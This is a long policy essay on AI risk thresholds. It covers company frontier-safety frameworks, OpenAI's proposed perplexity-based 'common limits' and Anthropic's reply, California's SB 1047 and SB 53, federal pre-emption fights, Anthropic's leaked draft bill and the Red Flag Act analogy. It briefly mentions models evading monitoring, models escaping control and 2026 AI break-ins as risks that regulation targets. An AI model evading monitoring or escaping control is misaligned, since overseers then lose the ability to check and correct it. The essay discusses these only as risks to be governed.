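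Words like "meaningful" and "significantly" caused little trouble while every model was far below the threshold. Now that models are close to it, whether they cross it depends on exactly what those words mean. xAI and Magic, a coding start-up, lean heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because it considers the science of risk assessment too young for anything rigid. In Kaplow's terms, the scores are closer to rules and the qualitative thresholds to standards. Scores are easy to check but last only as long as the benchmark, whereas qualitative thresholds last longer but leave the company that wants to release the model to decide what they mean.

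The EU's code deals with part of this problem. Signatories must define at least one level of risk that their model has not reached, so a company whose model passes its top level has to define another. The levels must also be measurable.

### What three companies changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each rewritten their biological-weapons thresholds. The table paraphrases an earlier and a later version of each.

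| Company | Earlier threshold | Later threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: access to the model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with a world without language models | 2025: the model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI | 2023: the model gives meaningfully improved help that lets anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a threat | 2025: the model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known threat |
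| Google DeepMind | February 2025: the model significantly helps an actor with few resources to follow scientific protocols, and so to cause mass casualties | September 2025: the model helps actors with low to medium resources in set scenarios, and so adds severe expected harm compared with a world without generative AI |

Anthropic's change made the threshold easier to test. The 2023 wording referred to the total risk of misuse, which nobody can measure directly, while the later wording specifies who gets the help and what they do with it. Anthropic described its October 2024 overhaul of the policy as a more flexible approach that drew on a year's experience.

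OpenAI's most useful change was to measure a model's help against what people had in 2021. The 2023 wording set no fixed baseline. As AI tools become ordinary, each new model improves less on what people already have, so a threshold measured against current tools gets harder to reach. With the 2021 baseline, a model counts as High if it gives a novice enough help, even if last year's model gave nearly as much.

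The same revision removed OpenAI's two lower levels, Low and Medium. Under the old system, OpenAI rated its o1-preview model Medium because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. The company presented the change as a simplification, since the two remaining levels each trigger specific duties. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved the subject to its other policies.

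Google DeepMind moved its definition away from help with scientific protocols and towards the harm that results. It said it wanted definitions that identified the most critical threats. This is a step in the direction Bennett Moses described, from a rule about anti-lock brakes to a duty to preserve life, and it has the same drawback. The newer definition should still work when the ways models help people change, but evaluators have to estimate expected harm to apply it, and Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision.

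These revisions have legal effect in California. Under SB 53, a large developer may rewrite its framework at any time, even to loosen a threshold, if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state then enforces the new version.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each reserved some freedom to respond to what other developers do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy of that year had a similar exception. Google DeepMind said that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them. Meta built the comparison into the threshold itself, which depends on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A Meta model would not do so uniquely if a rival's model gave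 the same help.

The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard protects people only if attackers can't get the same capabilities elsewhere. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no restrictions, a company that restricts its own model mostly inconveniences honest users and may lose customers and influence to less careful companies.

This argument is strongest when the rival has published its model's parameters, because it cannot take them back. It is much weaker when the rival runs the model on its own servers, where it can add safeguards later or block suspicious users.

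The main objection to judging each release by the risk it adds is that the baseline moves with the industry. Suppose five companies each accept a release if it raises the yearly risk of a disaster by no more than 1 in 1,000 above the existing level. Each release adds 0.8 in 1,000, so every company stays within its limit, but the total rises by 4 in 1,000. If the risk were measured from a fixed starting point, the second release would break the limit. British councils that based speed limits on how people already drove had the same problem.

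OpenAI's framework uses both baselines. It compares a model with the tools of 2021 to decide whether the model is dangerous, and if so, may look at the present industry to decide how much protection it needs. To adjust its protections based on the second comparison, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

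Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policies had committed it to stop training or releasing a model if it could not provide the required safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises a delay if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping alone while competitors carried on would not help anyone.

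Anthropic has still slowed down by choice. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Amodei said that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

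### Perplexity as a common measure

If companies relax their safeguards because of one another, they might do better to agree on a shared limit, and for that they need a shared measure. OpenAI proposed one in November 2026. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen in training, one token at a time, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that really came next the probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then:

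loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower values are better for both measures. Researchers call the loss *pretraining loss* when they measure it before the later stages of training.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the abilities of modern AI come mostly from pretraining, in which a model gets better at predicting a very large body of text. Measuring prediction might therefore help predict abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand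 and monitor their models well enough.

Pachocki also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code. METR's analysts fitted two straight lines to them, leaving out an internal model. The lines show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one, so models could reach a limit much sooner than it seemed in 2025.

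The steeper line may not last. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then in March 2026 released a model that combined two years of research. By this account, the sudden fall is mostly OpenAI catching up. That seems at least as likely as a lasting change of pace, but too few models have come out since February to tell.

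On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a general proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. The commentator Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as a roundabout way of having no limits.

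Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in it as the basis for a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, sets loss beside a general score for capability:

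| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss, but their scores ranged from 130 to 140.

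The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a developer can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to add ability. Lorica (2026) agrees in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that this incentive is a problem, and adds that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

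Some of the technical faults look easy to fix. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, the one that uses 100 tokens has a loss of 1.2 per token and the one that uses 150 has a loss of 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, as long as both companies used the same passage.

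Deliberate evasion is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a company that trains a model never to produce the letter Z. The model's perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would never reach the limit, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, and could advance very quickly once someone relaxed or broke the limit. They still think the proposal is worth adopting if an outside body judges compliance, partly because companies could improve an imperfect standard later.

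A loss limit would age better than a compute threshold as pretraining methods improve, because it would treat two models with the same loss alike, however much compute they took to train. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who prefers a loss limit for this reason. But progress in reinforcement learning would gradually make the limit less useful, as had already begun to happen with o1 and o3.

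### Capability thresholds against compute thresholds

Koessler and colleagues judge capability a better proxy for risk than compute, and easier to evaluate than risk itself. Capability does track risk more accurately than compute, but the advantage shrinks near the threshold, where evaluators can often say only that nobody can rule out that the model has the ability.

| | Training compute | Capability tests | Pretraining loss |
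|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the danger | Weak | Best of the three, if the tests are current | Moderate; misses later training |
| Cost | Low | High, and repeated for each model | Low |
| When the developer knows | Before training | During or after training | During pretraining, with forecasts earlier |
| What an outside checker needs | Records of chip use | Access to the model, ideally without its safeguards | The model before later training, and a shared test text |

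Capability tests take more work than measuring compute because people have to write the questions, run the trials and interpret the results, then repeat the process when models or tools improve. They also come later, because a developer can test partly trained models but can't measure an ability that the final stage of training hasn't yet produced. Duties that apply from the first day of training therefore still need a compute threshold.

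Outside checking is the weakest point of capability thresholds. An evaluator who can use only the public version of a model may see it refuse dangerous questions and learn nothing about what it could do if someone got past the refusals. The company therefore has to cooperate, and it also has to disclose that the model exists. Kaplan's figures included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and the last was well ahead of anything Anthropic had on sale.

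Koessler and colleagues would use compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for safeguards. SB 53 works roughly this way, since a large developer has to apply the capability thresholds in its framework only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

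## Lobbying over AI thresholds and the Red Flag Act comparison

California's law depends on a threshold of 10^26 operations, so changing that figure changes which models the law covers. Companies, campaigners and officials have been trying to change or remove such thresholds since 2024.

### The clauses that SB 1047 lost

*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how an early version of the bill allowed for a compute threshold that missed capable models or caught harmless ones. To keep up with better algorithms, one clause covered a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if its developer could expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more. If the compute needed for a given ability has halved every eight months since mid-2024, that clause would now reach models trained with about 8 × 10^24 operations, a little below the EU's threshold.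 Another clause, the "limited duty exemption", let a developer claim lighter duties if it determined that its model could not cause massive harm.

Lawmakers removed both clauses before the bill reached Governor Newsom. The post's writer thought that removing the exemption made the bill more expensive without making anyone safer. Lawmakers dropped the performance clause because of political pressure, though it also had a drafting problem. No developer had released a model above 10^26 in 2024, so a company would have had to compare its own model with one that did not exist. Without the two clauses, only the yearly update that a state agency was to make from 2027 could have corrected for better algorithms.

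An industry letter of 2024 warned that a specific compute figure might not capture the abilities or risks of future models, and Newsom's veto message made a similar point about small specialised models. This criticism was correct for the final bill, which lacked the performance clause that had addressed the problem in the earlier version. Some opponents might have liked that version even less. Other critics said that startups could not absorb the cost of compliance and that fear of liability would stop developers from publishing their models.

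### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Senator Wiener's second bill, SB 53, mainly required disclosure, but opponents still obtained many changes, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed just before the final votes. The revenue threshold for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The bill dropped independent audits, which were due to start in 2030. The Attorney General lost the power to adjust the bill's scope, and the Department of Technology would only recommend changes to the legislature instead.

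Lawmakers also amended the reporting rules so that companies must report several kinds of incident only if the incident causes harm. That change largely explains why companies had no duty to report the AI break-ins of 2026.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Winshell (2025) concluded in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the law. The committee said the changes were a response to opponents' concerns, which supports this conclusion.

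Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of SB 53's supporters. Its endorsement praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said the company would have preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state ones. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to accept SB 53. Its safety framework had been public since 2023, so the law would add little to its costs, and its largest rivals would have to publish one too.

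New York's RAISE Act moved in the same direction. By the time lawmakers amended it in March 2026, they had dropped its test for cheap distilled models and its whistleblower protections, and its figures matched California's. CSIS finds the same priorities in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and thinks a federal law could draw on their common elements.

The Massachusetts proposal went further than the others. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, it would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, and Anthropic disagreed with other big technology companies over it. Frequent audits would cost all of these companies money and could delay releases.

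### Attempts to override the states

Companies that fail to change a state law can ask Congress to pre-empt it, replacing state law on the subject with federal law or with nothing. In 2025 Republican senators proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with no federal law to replace it. When the moratorium seemed likely to break the rules for budget bills, they made it a condition of receiving federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it.

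The proposals of 2026 would replace state duties with federal ones. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that on 2 June OpenAI published a blueprint for what it called "reverse federalism", under which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law. The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft of their Great American AI Act. The draft kept the states' threshold of 10^26. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it also made revenue part of the definition of a frontier developer, whereas California uses revenue only to pick out developers for heavier duties.

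Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had yet proposed. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that the draft would do more harm than good as written because it pre-empted state laws so broadly.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a stronger version, the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Commerce Department suspend a model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, notes that the bill shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and that three of its four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. A federal law like this would have covered more of the summer's break-ins than SB 53 did.

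The Trump administration was divided over AI regulation. In May, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, favoured little or no regulation, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on the most advanced models.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing so fast that transparency was no longer enough, and that the government should have the power to block dangerous models. Its proposed rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic also said Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law was at least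 as strong as this framework.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

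The people who usually support AI regulation objected most. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The court would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm from leaving the model available. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, and Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators, so only another Act of Congress could tighten the rules, and the states could no longer step in.

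Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a translation of the June framework for offices that had asked to see one. He promised to rewrite the section on pre-emption. He also said that Anthropic had taken the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion from California law, and that it was probably time to look at them again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the figures had always been a compromise with industry, and that the summer's break-ins had shifted the balance of power towards people who wanted lower ones. The figures are another case of drafters copying a number from an earlier law after the circumstances of the original compromise have changed.

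Anthropic had its own reasons to want a judge to check the Commerce Department's power over it. In June the administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Hashim thought the draft read like a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch.

In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote again to urge Congress to act, but the piece was coldly received outside the company, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. A week later Amodei admitted that the draft's pre-emption had been too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the draft as a seemingly complete bill. He now wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He also promised to support compulsory testing and audits,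 and waiting periods when companies use AI to build better AI.

### Whether 10^25 would catch startups

Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft from the other side, asking on X on 17 October whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed figure, and said that big laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

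On the compute figure alone, Sacks is right. At Heim and Koessler's price, renting chips for 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024. If prices have kept halving every 2.1 years, it now costs a little over $3 million, which many startups can afford.

Anthropic's framework has a financial test as well as a compute threshold, so a startup with $50 million in revenue could train a model at 10^26 operations without being covered, unless it was spending more than $1 billion on research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies that would meet both tests as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. Sacks's objection, as EconoTimes reports it, concerns only the compute figure.

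Startups would therefore be safe if the final bill kept a financial test of that size. The word "eventually" is still partly justified, because a fixed sum of money becomes outdated like any other number. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew more than sevenfold in the first seven or eight months of 2026, and a startup that grew as fast would go from $75 million to over $500 million. A company with half a billion dollars in sales probably needs little protection, though some companies of that size would be far behind the frontier.

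A startup that builds on somebody else's open model has a better reason to worry. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks cites Cursor, a coding company, and Thinking Machines, which both trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 further on their own data. If a federal law counted the computing operations the original developer used in training, as California's definition of a frontier model does, such a startup might cross a compute threshold with little training of its own.

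Both sides have money at stake. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm, Craft Ventures, invests in startups, which benefit from a high threshold and from free models to build on. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and it gains if its rivals face costs it has already accepted. Sacks calls Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning the use of regulation to shut out competitors.

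In 1906, large American meatpackers also supported regulation that weighed more heavily on their smaller competitors. They had opposed federal inspection until the plan was for taxpayers to pay for it.

Amodei answered the charge in August. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, which is why many of them exempt firms with low revenue or low spending on training. Sam McCandlish's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 operations supports this. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 could bring many of Anthropic's own models under the law while adding no duties for a rival whose models already exceed 10^26, so a company that wanted only to burden competitors would have left the threshold at 10^26.

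The meatpackers' story fits the evaluators better than the compute figure. Under the leaked draft, a laboratory could choose and pay its own evaluator. If no standards governed these outside evaluations, they could give large companies a mark of approval at little cost.

### One argument for opposite demands

Almost everybody in these disputes agrees that fixed figures go out of date, but they draw different conclusions from it.

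| What they want | Who and when | How obsolescence comes into it |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | Industry critics of SB 1047, 2024 | A compute figure may not capture what future models can do |
| A higher threshold | Opponents of SB 53, on revenue, 2025; Sacks, on compute, 2026 | Sacks says the leading models have moved far above 10^25 |
| A lower threshold | Anthropic, 2026 | AI is advancing too fast for the existing disclosure laws |
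| Federal pre-emption | Senate Republicans, 2025; OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Critics say a federal law that no agency can update will age worse than state laws |

Knowing that a compute threshold is out of date does not show whether to raise or lower it, or by how much. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, and bigger training runs are a reason to raise it. Companies that want federal pre-emption usually complain about the patchwork of state laws, while opponents of pre-emption are more likely to raise the problem of rules becoming outdated. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that if Congress overrides many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

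In its comments on the California group's draft report, LawAI accepted that any numerical threshold will become obsolete but that the law still needs one. It concluded that officials should be able to change the threshold quickly and easily.

### How critics use the Red Flag Act

Opponents of AI regulation often cite the Red Flag Act. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research organisation, argues that regulators who face something new tend to manage the dangers they already know. According to the post, lawmakers knew about runaway horses, so they held cars to a walking pace, even though a trained driver has more control over a car than over a horse. This removed the car's main benefit, its speed. It also gave the public a false sense of security, because people who relied on the flag did not learn how to behave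 around fast traffic. The post suggests that European and American AI rules may make the same mistake.

Doug Kelly, who heads the advocacy group American Edge Project, is more worried about competition. In DC Journal, he asks whether policymakers are "red flagging" AI and handing an advantage to China. Legal critics of SB 1047 say the 1865 Act treated a fourteen-ton engine and a one-ton car alike because Parliament could not foresee the car. They fear that rigid definitions of a frontier model will become outdated in the same way and push development abroad.

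These accounts get some of the history wrong, because Parliament had dropped the flag rule in England before anyone sold a motor car. The error doesn't invalidate the argument, since the other restrictions did apply to cars.

### How well the comparison fits

The comparison is strongest where a rule covers machines that its drafters never considered. SB 53 covers every general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even a weak one, just as the 1865 Act covered every vehicle that moved without an animal. The final version of SB 1047 was even closer to the 1865 Act. It had lost the limited duty exemption, so it would have required even a harmless model above its thresholds to have a means of shutting it down. Supporters of the state laws can reply that only a handful of developers have models above the threshold, that the heavier duties apply only to rich developers, and that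 California has to review its definitions every year. This is a fair answer for now, but it will get weaker as ordinary models pass 10^26, because the yearly review produces only a recommendation.

The duties the two laws impose are less alike. The 1865 Act limited cars to walking pace, which defeated the purpose of buying one. SB 53 lets a company train and release any model it likes, provided it publishes the required documents and reports serious incidents. Its requirements are more like the number plates and licences that British motorists accepted in 1903 and still use.

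Critics can fairly reply that paperwork has a fixed cost, which weighs more on small firms, and that a government that starts by requiring disclosure may go on to require permission. Sacks says a regulator would create "a DMV for AI" (the DMV is the American office that issues driving licences), with models held up for approval while China carries on. Several 2026 proposals would let the government block a model, and such a power resembles a speed limit much more than a reporting duty does. The Red Flag comparison is therefore a better argument against a badly designed blocking power than against SB 53. Even then, the FRONTIER Act would require a finding about a particular model, whereas the 1865 limits applied to every vehicle without proof that it was dangerous.

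While British law in 1895 was too strict with light cars, today's AI rules also err by being too lenient. The compute threshold of 10^26 operations now misses most of the 2026 models from one of the leading developers, and repealing it would still leave those models outside the law.

Critics might say that a threshold is arbitrary if it burdens one model and ignores an equally capable one, and that the public may wrongly assume somebody is watching the second. The AEI post's point about false security applies well here, but it supports using a different threshold or a better measure. In 1896, Parliament likewise created a separate class for light vehicles instead of simply repealing the engine laws.

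The largest and most important difference between early cars and AI is the kind of harm involved. Frightened horses and damaged lanes were common, local and easy to see, so Parliament could loosen the rules, watch what happened and tighten them again, as it did with speed limits in the 1930s. AI laws are meant to prevent disasters that may never happen but could be enormous, such as an epidemic started with a model's help. Waiting for accidents to show which rules are needed would be a poor method for AI, because the first one could kill a very large number of people.

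Suppose an AI law costs companies $100 million a year. If the disaster it guards against would do $1 billion of damage, the law must prevent one every ten years to be worth the money. For a $100 billion disaster, preventing one in a thousand years is enough. Nobody can measure a yearly chance of one in a thousand for something that has never happened. Critics can therefore call the danger speculative, and supporters can justify almost any rule by imagining a bigger disaster. The AEI post warns that a government that tried to manage every uncertainty would never permit any innovation, and Kelly lists benefits, from better crops to new medicines, that strict rules might delay.

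This is a serious objection to heavy restrictions but a much weaker one to light restrictions, because a smaller chance of disaster is enough to justify a lighter rule. The 1865 Act placed a heavy burden on motorists to address a danger that light cars hardly posed, while publishing a safety framework costs a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars very little.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of approvals. Under product liability, courts make a company pay for damage after its product causes it. Liability does not depend on compute, so it cannot go out of date in the way a threshold does. It works well for damage that a company can afford to pay for. But a company that causes an epidemic could not compensate the victims, so the threat of paying gives it too little reason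 to be careful.

In the Red Flag story the rules were too strict, but early American steamboat laws were too weak. From 1838 inspectors had to check that boilers were safe, but the law did not define "safe", and many inspectors knew little about boilers. Congress added detailed tests in 1852. In April 1865, about ten weeks before Parliament passed the Red Flag Act, the overloaded steamboat Sultana, which had a badly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed an estimated 1,700 people. Congress set up a national inspection service in 1871. Boilers had been exploding for decades by then, so nobody disputed the danger, whereas the disasters that AI legislators fear most are still disputed.

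## Ways to keep a threshold up to date

Parliament kept the authority to change the 20 mph limit for British cars, while American export officials could revise their computer limits by regulation. Lawmakers who write compute thresholds for AI have mostly chosen something between the two, and some researchers prefer thresholds that would adjust automatically.

### Amendment by the legislature

Unless a law provides otherwise, only the legislature can change its figures. This has some advantages for the people the law regulates, because a bill is public for months before it takes effect and its sponsors have to defend the new figure. But updates depend on legislators finding the time.

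Legislatures can amend a threshold quickly. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and by March 2026 lawmakers had removed its $100 million minimum for compute cost, according to the Center for Data Innovation. But the governor and the legislature had already agreed to amend the Act when it was signed, so this is weak evidence of how soon New York would revisit the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations in an ordinary year.

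California's timetable is slower. A bill there normally takes effect on the 1 January after it passes, unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent. A change that officials recommend on New Year's Day 2027 would therefore probably apply from 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by almost two-thirds in a year. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of ability would be nearly three times too high when it took effect, unless legislators allowed for expected progress, as export officials did in 1996 when they based a limit on the computers they expected two years later.

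### Amendment by an agency

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have let the state's Government Operations Agency change the bill's 10^26 threshold in yearly updates, with a new board's approval. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26.

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (California State Assembly analysis, July 2025). He objected to the bill's focus on the largest models. The annual update would not have resolved this objection, because the agency could have changed the compute figure but not stopped using compute as the measure. Still, the vetoed bill had a better way of keeping pace than the one Newsom signed a year later.

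In the EU, Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware efficiency. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the new figure and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object and can take three more. Either can reject the figure but not rewrite it, and it takes effect if neither objects. This is much faster than passing the Act itself, which took more than three years from proposal to law.

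By late August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force, the Commission had not changed the figure, which the Center for Data Innovation still gave as 10^25. The Commission says it aims to capture the most advanced models, which favours a higher figure now that dozens of models pass 10^25. But Article 51(3) mentions better algorithms, which favour a lower one.

The Commission also has less need than California to update its threshold quickly, because rebuttal and designation let it correct for an outdated figure one model at a time. However, its officials must decide each case.

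### California's annual review

An early version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General power to make rules about the law's definitions, an arrangement similar to the EU's, but lawmakers replaced it with an advisory process, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. Every year, the Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer and recommend to the legislature whether and how to change them, but it cannot change them itself.

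The California Department of Technology publishes the criteria in SB 53. The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and must follow a federal definition as far as that fits the law's purposes. It must also take account of input from academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. The other three criteria are that developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply to them, that this should be simple to determine, and that outsiders should be able to check it.

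These last three criteria favour training compute over capability tests. The criterion about federal rules has little effect so far, because no federal statute defines a frontier model and developers could not run the classified tests in the June 2026 executive order themselves before training. A department that followed the criteria closely would probably keep a compute threshold and change only the number.

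The criteria are less helpful for choosing the threshold itself. The statute requires a definition that applies to models at the frontier, which suggests raising the threshold as the frontier advances. The law firm Orrick reads the review this way, as a guard against "scope creep" when more models pass 10^26. But the department would have to recommend a lower threshold to cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

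The first report is due on or before 1 January 2027. In August 2026 the state's register of agency reports had none on file, though its entry, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, already listed due dates through 2039. The department stopped taking public input on 1 June 2026, before the public debate about that summer's AI break-ins and six months before McCandlish disclosed how little compute most Claude models had used.

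The early cutoff is unfortunate because collecting evidence is a large part of SB 53's purpose. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 should ease this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know, so that later rules rest on better information. The annual review is the obvious place to use that information, but this works only if the department collects it close to the deadline.

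### The report of November 2026

On 18 November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations separate from the annual review. Governor Newsom had requested them in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, after the break-ins. The order gave the agency until 16 November to advise on at least four changes to state law: placing independent verification organisations (private bodies that the state certifies to examine AI systems) inside AI laboratories, having them check companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of a reportable incident. The order does not mention the compute threshold or the annual review, and the Department of Technology must still send the legislature its own report.

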